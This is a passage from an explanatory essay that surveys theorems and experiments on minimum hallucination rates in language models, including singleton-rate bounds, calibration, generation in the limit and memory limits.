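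In the extreme case, an attacker chooses questions to make a chatbot fail instead of drawing them from μ, and can repeat any question that works. The existence of failing inputs then matters more than their probability under μ. Developers can respond by limiting what the system accepts or by adding the new questions to the training data. The theorem then applies to the new distribution, if that distribution stays the same long enough to sample.

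### When one error is too many

A system with an error rate of one in a million that answers a million independent questions has about a 63% chance of making at least one error. An error is harmless in film trivia, but not where it could release a dangerous chemical. Suzuki and colleagues limit their conclusion to applications where information theory's treatment of small probabilities causes no problems. Information theorists study communication without any errors as a separate problem.

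The theorem allows any positive ε, so the developer could choose a smaller one. In the formula's worst case, making δ 1,000 times smaller multiplies the data needed by more than 1,000. If the developer also has to cover longer questions to achieve this, each extra character multiplies the data by at least another 27. Where a single error is intolerable, a proof that the probability of error can approach zero is not enough to justify using the system. The acceptable risk depends on the harm an error would do and on how often the alternatives fail, so the diagonal theorem alone is not enough to reject the system.

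### Can computability theory ever set an error rate?

None of these objections shows that the diagonal argument explains the errors people see. The theorem holds whether a chatbot gets 0.001% or 60% of its questions wrong, so something else must determine the actual rate.

Results about the halting problem show how failures can be infinite in number but rare. No program can solve the problem in every case, but *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a fast method that works for almost all programs on one standard type of idealised computer. This computer has n internal states and a head that moves along a tape with a left end but no right end. The method runs the program for at most n steps. As n grows, the share of programs it settles approaches 100%, because the head of a typical program wanders at random and soon falls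 off the left end, which stops the computation.

The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this sensitivity to the type of tape unsatisfactory. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, consider programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They give equal weight to all programs of up to n bits and count a missing answer as an error. For every algorithm, the share of errors then stays above some positive number once n is large enough.

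So undecidability can produce a floor on the error rate. This doesn't contradict Theorem 21, because different things grow in the two results. Bienvenu and colleagues fix the algorithm and let the programs get longer, until they are longer than any it could have memorised. In Suzuki and colleagues' result, the training data grows while the distribution of questions stays fixed, and a fixed distribution must give nearly all its weight to strings below some length.

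Bienvenu and colleagues could derive a minimum error rate only after specifying how the programs are written and how often each one comes up. Anyone who attributes a chatbot's error rate to uncomputability has to do the same for its users' questions, and show that users ask uncomputable ones often enough to produce that rate. Questions about birthdays and court cases are computable.

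## When does a theorem set a minimum error rate?

A program can look up birthdays in a table of names and dates, but a language model has to learn them from what it has read. Knowing a million other birthdays does not help it with the next one. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. A model can learn the rule behind systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, and get them right even if they appear nowhere in its data.

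A model that guesses a birthday missing from its training data is almost always wrong. A theorem can derive a minimum error rate from this if it also establishes how often such questions come up and why the model guesses instead of declining to answer. Kalai and Vempala get the frequency from a statistical estimate published in 1953, and they derive the guessing from the assumption that the model is calibrated.

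### Facts that appear once

Suppose training examples are independent draws from a distribution over facts. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be a fact absent from the examples. Nobody can measure it without knowing the distribution, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. Papers on hallucination call this share the singleton rate or the monofact rate.

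Ten examples can show why it works. Six give Albert Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of two obscure people, once each. If you remove any one example, the other nine still contain its fact unless it was about one of the obscure people. So two of the ten examples would have been new if they had arrived last, and 20% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the eleventh will be new. An estimate from only ten examples could easily be far off, but with a million, a formula that Kalai and colleagues use puts it within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass, with 99% probability, whatever the distribution.

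The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. Half the people in this small data set appear only once, but the rate is 20% because most of the examples concern Einstein. Collecting more data does not eliminate facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once, even as the data set grows.

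### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without a prompt. Its training documents each contain at most one fact and no falsehoods, and the world never changes. These conditions are ideal on purpose, so that nobody can blame the hallucinations on bad data. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

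where n is the number of training documents. The terms work as follows:

- The monofact rate stands in for the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what, where and when appear only once, which would make this term 50%.
- To measure miscalibration, take all the statements to which the model gives the same probability, average their real probabilities, and do this for every such group. Miscalibration is the largest gap between the model's probability for any set of statements and the averaged one.
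- The third term depends on how far plausible falsehoods outnumber facts. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, it subtracts only 0.03 percentage points.
- The last term allows for an unlucky sample. With a million documents, it subtracts 0.7 points.

Kalai and Vempala measure calibration on whole statements because a model can be calibrated word by word and still write mostly gibberish, as the old trigram models did.

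The bound also assumes regularity, which means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability. This makes the facts arbitrary. A weaker version allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, and multiplies the third term by r. If many people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound is useless. Kalai and Vempala accept this limitation because a model could learn these habits and hallucinate less.

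Under these assumptions, a calibrated model must give unseen statements at least roughly the total probability they have in real text. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate from the same assumptions. They describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in the training data. With a probability equal to the monofact rate, it writes a random unseen statement, and otherwise it repeats a memorised fact. Although it would make a terrible language model, it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

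They write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because post-training can lower the rate while making the model less calibrated.

For birthdays, the 2024 bound is nearly useless. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. With a monofact rate of 20%, the bound would give no minimum error rate above zero. A different, later proof gave a useful minimum for birthdays.

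### Judging and writing

Kalai and colleagues arrived at that proof by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They released it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| members. A judge takes a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 in the paper is

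err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake:

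1. The judge accepts a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, which doubles to 1/|E|. The model writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, since otherwise the judge would have rejected it. So accepted falsehoods add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. The judge rejects a valid statement. Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling this share gives the total probability of the rejected statements in the training distribution. The model gives the rejected statements the same total, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can belong to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest belongs to falsehoods.

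Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The proof doesn't rely on any property of transformers or on models writing one word at a time. If the judge can do no better than chance, err_iiv is one half, and a calibrated model will write falsehoods almost every time.

### A billion birthdays

Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer questions, and Theorem 3 applies it to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of every other question. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

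err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate (not counting abstentions), min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because every question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention.

The training data contains no information about the questions it leaves unanswered, so the proof can treat their answers as if they were drawn at random after training. By then, the dates the judge accepts are already fixed, so on average it misclassifies half of the test items about these questions. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles this bound to about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

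Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates, N is one billion, and δ is zero. Then 2/364 is 0.55 percentage points. The third term is (35 + 124.3)/31,623, or 0.50 points. The floor is

20% − 0.55% − 0.50% = 18.9%

Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly reaches this floor. It memorises every answer in the data. For a question that the data leaves unanswered, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. It is perfectly calibrated. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is no more than

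sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

which in this example is 20% − 0.05% + 0.04%, or almost exactly 20%. So the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can guarantee here lies between 18.9% and 20%. Few results about hallucination are this precise.

The precision depends on a large sample. With a million examples, the minimum error rate in the same case falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 it disappears. It falls because the proof subtracts a larger allowance for chance when the sample is smaller, not because models become more accurate.

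The floor also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training data mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it doesn't hold. That is likely if users ask about obscure people more often than the data mentions them, but the error rate could be well below the floor if users ask mostly about celebrities.

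### Questions with no floor

Kalai and Vempala prove their bound separately for each type of fact, so a model can have a high minimum error rate for birthdays and no minimum for country capitals. Capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the lower bound is negative. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't imply this, because the bound would also hold for a model that got every capital wrong.

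The theorem does not apply to arithmetic, because the answers to different sums are not independent. A model that has learned to add can answer sums it has never seen.

Invented references to books and papers have been one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination, but the bound gives little reason to expect them. Authors and institutions want people to notice their work, so a typical reference appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes, and few should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suspect that a model doesn't have enough capacity to store so many references along with everything else it learns. Kalai and colleagues note that a database of titles compiled from the same training data would be more reliable than a neural network.

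OpenAI's preprint gives another example of an error that did not come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. Counting letters is awkward for models because they process text as tokens rather than letters, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, the difference in their answers came from the models themselves.

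Errors like these can be reduced. No theorem about missing facts sets a minimum rate for them, and developers have removed some of them by changing the model or giving it a database. To find out whether a given kind of error has a minimum rate, a developer can start by counting how often the relevant facts appear in the training data.

### Why pretrained models guess

The floor applies only if δ is small, and there is good reason to expect this after pretraining. Pretraining usually minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for text x. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the statements the judge would accept by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities so that the total is still 1. They show that δ equals the steepness of the loss at s = 1 as s varies. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger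 or smaller s would reduce the loss, so training has missed an easy improvement.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They had each model answer the same question several times and used another model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. For example, they were right on about 70% of the questions where their confidence was 70%.

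Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and asking a model to reason step by step before answering both broke this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can learn to adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is hard to predict when a long chain of reasoning comes before the answer.

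Similarly, OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Both findings are indirect evidence about δ, because they concern a model's confidence in its answers to test questions, while δ compares the model with its training text at a single threshold. Anyone with access to the training data could estimate δ directly by comparing how often training texts and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold.

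### Getting below the floor

Each percentage point of δ lowers the floor by one point. In the birthday example, a δ of 5 points leaves a floor of 13.9%, a δ of 10 points leaves 8.9%, and above 18.9 points there is no floor. What happens to the errors is another matter. Suppose that the training data always gives a date, and that exactly 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays it never mentions. Three models answer all the other questions correctly and differ only in how they handle these:

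| Response when the birthday is missing from the data | δ (percentage points) | Floor | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any of the 365 dates at random | 0 | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| Always gives the same date for the same person | 19.9 | None | 19.9% |
| Says "I don't know" | 20 | None | 0% |

The model in the middle row is badly miscalibrated because it assigns probability 1 to a date that is almost always wrong. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for it, but its miscalibration prevents no errors. Only the last model's miscalibration reduces errors. That model is miscalibrated because it abstains on 20% of questions, while the training data contains no abstentions.

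Post-training can move a model towards the last row by rewarding it for abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. The preprint's example of a system that never hallucinates is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little incentive to train models to abstain, because most benchmarks give no credit for it.

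Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could also escape by giving up calibration in some other way. They define innovation as the probability that a model writes a statement absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, with at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, the expected hallucination rate is at least

innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. If K/|U| is one in a million and 5% of a model's output is new, nearly all of that 5% will be false. The only sure way to avoid these errors is never to write anything new. The model can still abstain, because Kalai and Vempala don't count a document without a factual claim as a hallucination.

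To test the idea, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. Human judges and four language models then decided whether the output could pass for a review. The share of output that failed rose closely with the share that was new. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether modern language models behave the same way.

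This is open to doubt because the result depends on regularity, under which a model has no grounds for preferring one unseen statement to another. A model that can do a calculation or look up a public record does have grounds. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucinations without stopping it from writing new things.

### Repeating 5% of the examples

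In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 bound in experiments that *PNAS* published in February 2026. They wanted to vary the monofact rate and miscalibration separately to see how each affected the hallucination rate.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each fact was a record from the film database IMDb that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily join the start of one record to the end of another, which produces a plausible but false record.

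Miao and Kearns controlled the monofact rate by varying how many copies of each fact they put into a pool, from which they drew 10,000 training examples. The numbers of copies came from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Changing one parameter of the distribution moved the monofact rate anywhere between about 0% and 100%. As the monofact rate rose over that range, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to only about 50%. The bound permits this gap between the two rates because miscalibration rose too.

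They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by giving some training examples extra weight. In one experiment, giving double weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The benefit was largest where the monofact rate was high. It disappeared when they repeated every example, because that left the proportions unchanged.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four transformer models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. In one run, the monofact rate was 27.65%. After two-thirds of the training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest model, then fell by about 40% in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would have become 30%.

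The paper's abstract gives this as a reduction of "up to 40%", but results varied by model. GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucinated more when the repetition came late in training and only 8% to 10% less when it came early. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

Miao and Kearns also estimated how much computing is needed. Depending on the data and the amount of repetition, they report reductions of up to 38% with 1.5 times the original computing, and up to 62% with 2.5 times. These figures apply to small models that developers could train many times with little computing. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the same figures may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

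A bigger limitation is that Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote without a question to answer. They think that repetition makes a model more confident about some facts, so that it writes about those and less often about uncertain ones. A chatbot can't choose which facts to write about when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. If that birthday is missing from the data, repeating other birthdays won't supply it, and the model can avoid a likely error only by abstaining.

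Their figures are consistent with this. They also measured how often the models incorrectly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the repetition began, T5-Small's error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then levelled off near its earlier value. Without the repetition, it kept falling slowly. Repetition therefore reduced one kind of error but prevented a small improvement in another.

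Developers commonly remove duplicates from training data, and Miao and Kearns conclude that they should not always do so. The experiments support trying to keep some duplicates, but a low singleton rate is not a goal in itself. Copying every document once would reduce the measured rate to zero without adding any information. The bound would not imply fewer errors, because it assumes that the examples are drawn independently, and copies are not. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that repetition could make it worse at learning general rules.

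### Discoveries among the unseen statements

Some true statements appear nowhere in the training data, and scientists would like models to find them. In July 2026, a mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions this result and applies the missing-mass argument to discoveries.

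They first show that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for discovery. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and nearly all are false, any new statement a model makes is almost certainly false. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling. Each has a probability between α and β of being true. If a model writes statements from the frontier, then

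α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries ÷ expected frontier hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for each hallucination. If the chance is 10%, it should make one discovery for every nine hallucinations. Frontier statements that are more likely to be true give a better ratio, but the discoveries are less surprising.

They also derive upper and lower limits on the probability of a discovery. Leaving out the small corrections for sample size and sparsity, these are

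α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration) ≤ discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + miscalibration)

where ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. The monofact rate, which raises the floor on hallucinations, here raises the limits on discoveries as well.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model received chemical elements, some desired properties and partial information about the crystal structure, and had to name the exact material. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test used materials that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the genomics task, the model had to propose a change to a DNA sequence that would give it a particular pattern of activity in three cell types.

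In both tasks, models trained on data with more one-off examples made more discoveries. This held whether gpt-oss-20b had more or less time to reason. It also held with the number of different chemical systems fixed, so the variety of the data doesn't explain it. On unseen materials from the same database copy as the training data, more one-off examples led to more discoveries and more hallucinations.

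The relationship disappeared when the models trained for three or five passes over the same data instead of one. Where the monofact rate was high, the extra passes made the models more miscalibrated and led them to make fewer discoveries. Repeating examples may therefore be a poor way to reduce hallucinations in a model meant for research, although these runs repeated the whole data set rather than a chosen 5%.

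The experiments fit the theory only loosely. In the materials task, a "monofact" is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears once, rather than a single fact. The test gives credit only for the exact material in the database, so a different material with the right properties counts as a failure. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. Without them, a laboratory can't calculate how many false proposals to expect for each real discovery.

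## What else must be given up to lower the error rate?

OpenAI points out in its preprint that a model makes no errors if it answers every question with "I don't know" or only recites a text that contains no errors, but neither system is much use. Several theorems concern systems that attempt more than this. Depending on the theorem, a system that makes fewer errors must produce less varied output, make fewer new statements, use more memory, or commit to a view of what the world is like. These trade-offs apply to a given system only if the theorem's assumptions hold for it.

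### Valid but narrow

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game between a learner and an opponent. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements of some kind. The opponent secretly picks one language from a list that both players know, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string the opponent has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the learner which of its strings were wrong. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language.

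They prove that one method succeeds for every countable list, even an infinite one. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that for many such lists no method can work out which language the opponent picked.

The obvious method is to use the first language on the list that fits all the strings so far. It fails if the list starts with all whole numbers, followed by the even numbers, and the opponent picks the even numbers. Every even number is also a whole number, so no example ever rules out the first language, and the learner may go on producing odd numbers for ever. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this:

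1. Discard every language that lacks one of the revealed strings.
2. Of the remaining languages, keep each one that lies entirely inside all the remaining ones before it.
3. After t examples, consider only the first t languages on the list, and produce a new string from the last one kept.

With enough examples, every language listed before the true one either drops out or contains the true one. The method therefore keeps the true language, and any later language it keeps lies inside the true one. A string from the last language it keeps is then valid, even though the learner may never know which language is true.

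The drawback is that the last language kept can become smaller and smaller. If the true language is the even numbers, a learner that produces only powers of two, from 2 upwards, is never wrong. But only 20 of the first million even numbers are powers of two, and the share falls towards zero as the range grows. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) calls this a trade-off between validity and breadth, and notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether the trade-off was necessary.

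In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that avoiding errors generally requires giving up breadth, under a strict definition of breadth. Their definition requires the learner to become able to produce every unseen string of the language and nothing else. For a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, no training method achieves this for most lists of candidate languages. It becomes possible for every countable list if the learner also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. Human raters supply something similar in post-training when they mark answers as false.

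The trade-off is much milder under a less strict definition, at least in this game. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a method that works for every countable list, eventually makes no errors, and covers at least half of the language. No method can guarantee more than half, because the learner gets no credit for strings that the opponent reveals first.

Unlike a chatbot, the learner in this game is never asked a question, so it can keep to strings it is sure of. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can also state in advance how many different examples the learner needs before its errors stop, but for infinite lists they guarantee only that the errors will eventually stop.

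### Languages with a minimum error rate

In the original game, a learner fails if it makes infinitely many errors, however rare they are. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) instead measures the long-run share of turns on which the learner is wrong.

Their first example uses paths through a tree that splits in two at every fork. The first fork on a path holds one string, the second holds two, and so on. A language is all the strings along one endless path. When the opponent reveals one string at a fork, the learner knows that the others at that fork are valid too. It has to guess only when the opponent reveals the last of them, because it does not know which way the path turns next. The opponent can make every one of these guesses wrong. But 100 forks hold 5,050 strings, so 100 errors are about 2% of the turns, and after 1,000 forks the figure is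 about 0.2%. As in the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, the learner makes infinitely many errors, but the error rate falls towards zero.

Panigrahi and colleagues can set the minimum error rate by changing how many strings each fork holds and how many of them are valid. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection of languages on which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower.

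The simplest collection, which contains every infinite set of whole numbers, also has the highest minimum. The opponent always reveals one more than the highest number either player has named so far. If it starts with 1 and the learner guesses 2, the opponent reveals 3. If the learner then guesses 10, the opponent reveals 11. The revealed numbers only go up, so 2, 10 and every other guess the learner makes are invalid.

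The collections with a 100% floor are all uncountable, which means that no numbered list can hold them. Computer programs can be numbered, so the sets that programs can recognise form a countable collection, and for that collection some learner makes only finitely many errors. (The theorem allows the learner to be any mathematical function, so a computer might not be able to run it.) The opponent also tailors the truth to defeat a particular learner, as in the diagonal argument. Nobody has given a reason to think that facts about birthdays or court cases are like this.

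In the same paper, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which a learner can eventually stop making errors, but the share of the language it covers may be as low as zero. For this collection, no amount of hallucination guarantees a larger share.

They also point out that the error rate depends on how often a system repeats itself. Suppose a program states the same true fact 99 times for each new falsehood. Its error rate is 1%, but nearly all the distinct statements it has made are false. A developer who wants to know how much false material a model produces should count distinct statements as well as answers.

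### When new statements are nearly all false

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner produces only new strings, and eventually all of them are valid. In Das and Srivastava's setting, nearly everything new that a model writes is false. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what can be inferred from the training data. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, seeing 2, 4 and 6 can rule out candidate languages and so help the learner decide whether 8 is valid. Das and Srivastava assume that all unseen statements remain equally likely to be true, whatever the data contains.

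More data does not help if the model still writes new statements just as often. Das and Srivastava prove that, in that case, no collection of text is large enough to remove the errors. Kalai and Vempala's bound had left this open. One version of it, which uses the same assumptions as Das and Srivastava, gives no minimum error rate once there are more training documents than unseen statements per fact.

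Their setting also defines a fact narrowly, as anything that can appear in the source of the training data. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a correct statement that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The result does not apply to a system that has some evidence about statements it has not seen.

### What the learner knows in advance

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) ask how much of this evidence a learner needs before it sees any data. In their setting, all the training data is true, and the hallucination rate is the probability that the model writes something outside the set of facts.

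The argument starts with a learner that has to choose between two ready-made models, one that never hallucinates and one that always does. For any method of choosing and any amount of data, there is a world in which the method picks the hallucinating model at least one time in three.

In the proof, the numbers between 0 and 1 stand for statements. One model writes random numbers from the lower half of this range, and the other writes random numbers from the upper half. In one world, every number in the lower half is true, along with a huge but finite set of scattered numbers in the upper half. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half of the training data comes from each half of the range. Unless one of the scattered numbers appears twice in the training data, the data looks the same in either world, so the learner has no reason to prefer one model. But a model that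 writes random numbers from the half with the scattered truths has no chance of writing a true one.

Real developers can choose among more than two models. A learner that can build any model could build one that only repeats its training data, which never produces a falsehood in this setting. Wu and colleagues therefore require the model to be at least as informative as the source of the data. One way to measure informativeness is the probability that the model writes something outside the training set.

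This is possible if the learner knows in advance that the facts follow one of a limited family of patterns. For example, it may know that a lift that can carry one load can also carry any lighter one. A single record showing that a lift can carry 600 kilograms then lets it write hundreds of new true statements, such as "this lift can carry 437 kilograms".

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how loosely such knowledge constrains the facts. It is the largest number of statements that could be true or false in every combination. For the lift it is 1, because the lift cannot carry 600 kilograms and fail to carry 300. For birthdays it equals the number of people, since one person's birthday rules out nothing about anyone else's. Wu and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of examples is

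n = C × (VC dimension × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the tolerated hallucination rate, δ is the allowance for an unlucky sample, and C is a constant. Halving the hallucination rate therefore takes a little more than twice as much data. For the least favourable families of patterns, no method can manage with much less.

Even correct prior knowledge may not be enough if the learner must choose from a fixed set of models. Wu and colleagues imagine two possible sets of 100 facts that have one fact in common. If the training data contains only that shared fact, a learner that must adopt one whole set can do no better than guess at random, and the wrong choice makes 99% of its output false. A learner without this restriction could repeat the one fact it has seen.

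This guarantee of fewer errors requires assuming that the facts belong to a particular family, and it fails if they do not. Wu and colleagues also admit that their learning rule takes too much computation to be practical. They compare it with post-training, in which a reward model built from human judgements similarly helps separate acceptable statements from unacceptable ones. Developers who use human feedback, logical rules or a trusted database give the learner information that their impossibility theorem assumes it lacks.

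### How many bits does a fact need?

All these results concern limits on what a learner can infer. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, remove those limits by assuming that a model has seen every fact and can treat everything else as false. The model still makes errors if it lacks the memory to store all the facts exactly.

They compare it to a Bloom filter, which records which items are on a list without storing the items themselves. A small one might have ten cells, all set to 0. A fixed formula assigns two cells to each possible item, and storing an item sets its two cells to 1. To check an item, the program looks at its cells and answers "yes" if both contain 1. Suppose it has stored two birthdays:

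| Item | Its cells | On the list? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, 7 November | 2 and 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Albert Einstein, 14 March | 4 and 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Albert Einstein, 2 June | 3 and 9 | No | No |
| Marie Curie, 8 May | 4 and 7 | No | Yes |

The last answer is a false positive, because adding Einstein set cell 4 to 1 and adding Curie set cell 7 to 1. The filter accepts every item on the list and some that are not on it. More cells would make false positives rarer.

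If the facts are random and very rare among plausible statements, any such system that accepts every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods needs at least

log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

so each halving of the false-positive rate costs one more bit per fact. The next table applies this to 10,000 real identity numbers among the 10 trillion possible numbers with 13 digits. The last row gives the size of a complete list, compressed as far as possible.

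| False-positive rate | Minimum bits per fact | False numbers accepted for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 100 million |
| 1% | 6.6 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1 million |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 1,000 |
| Zero | 31.3 | 0 |

Guo and Li write that eliminating false positives would take unlimited memory, but this is true only as the number of plausible falsehoods grows without limit. In this example, the complete list fits in about 39 kilobytes.

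A system can also save memory by forgetting. If it wrongly rejects a share f of the facts, the minimum becomes

(1 − f) × log₂((1 − f)/ε) + f × log₂(f/(1 − ε))

With 6.6 bits of memory per fact, a system that accepts every fact also accepts 1% of falsehoods. A system that rejects half of the facts can lower this to about one in 40,000 with the same memory.

Guo and Li prove that if training penalises a model by log-loss, the usual measure for probabilities, the model uses limited memory most efficiently by giving a certain share of falsehoods the same high confidence as facts. The best strategy gives every fact and each of these falsehoods the same confidence, and gives all other falsehoods a confidence of zero. No cut-off can separate the facts from the falsehoods that share their score. This offers an explanation of why models are often confident when they are wrong. A general shortage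 of memory would not explain this by itself, because it could instead leave a model unsure about everything it half remembers.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters from all other such strings. A model with one parameter per string gave some of the other strings the same high scores as the 15,145. The information in the scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. When Guo and Li gave more weight in training to recognising the 15,145 strings, false positives rose sharply.

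They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 numbers at a time. Some runs used invented 13-digit identity numbers. Others used the ISBNs of real books from the Open Library catalogue, mixed with false ISBNs that imitated real publishers' prefixes. Across twelve runs, the information in the scores was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between real and invented numbers. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

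These experiments fit the theory closely, but they tested only recognition. The model estimated how likely a number was to be on the list and did not have to write an answer. Guo and Li also chose facts with almost no pattern, for which the theory should work best.

A model with billions of parameters could run short of memory for a 39-kilobyte list because fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. These stored between 0.17 and 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. Guo and Li argue that large models have a similar problem in ordinary training, because grammar and reasoning reduce the training loss more than rare facts do and take up capacity first. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 fictional profiles. For people who appeared four times in the training data, a model with about 253 million parameters got only about 40%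 of answers right, and a model with 7.2 million parameters invented almost all of its answers.

The memory tradeoff may be the easiest of these for a developer to avoid. Guo and Li note that the limit no longer matters when a model can look facts up in an external source. The model then has to find the right record and report it correctly, which their theorem does not cover. Further training on the relevant facts also helps, because the model then uses more of its capacity for them.

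### An auction with four rules

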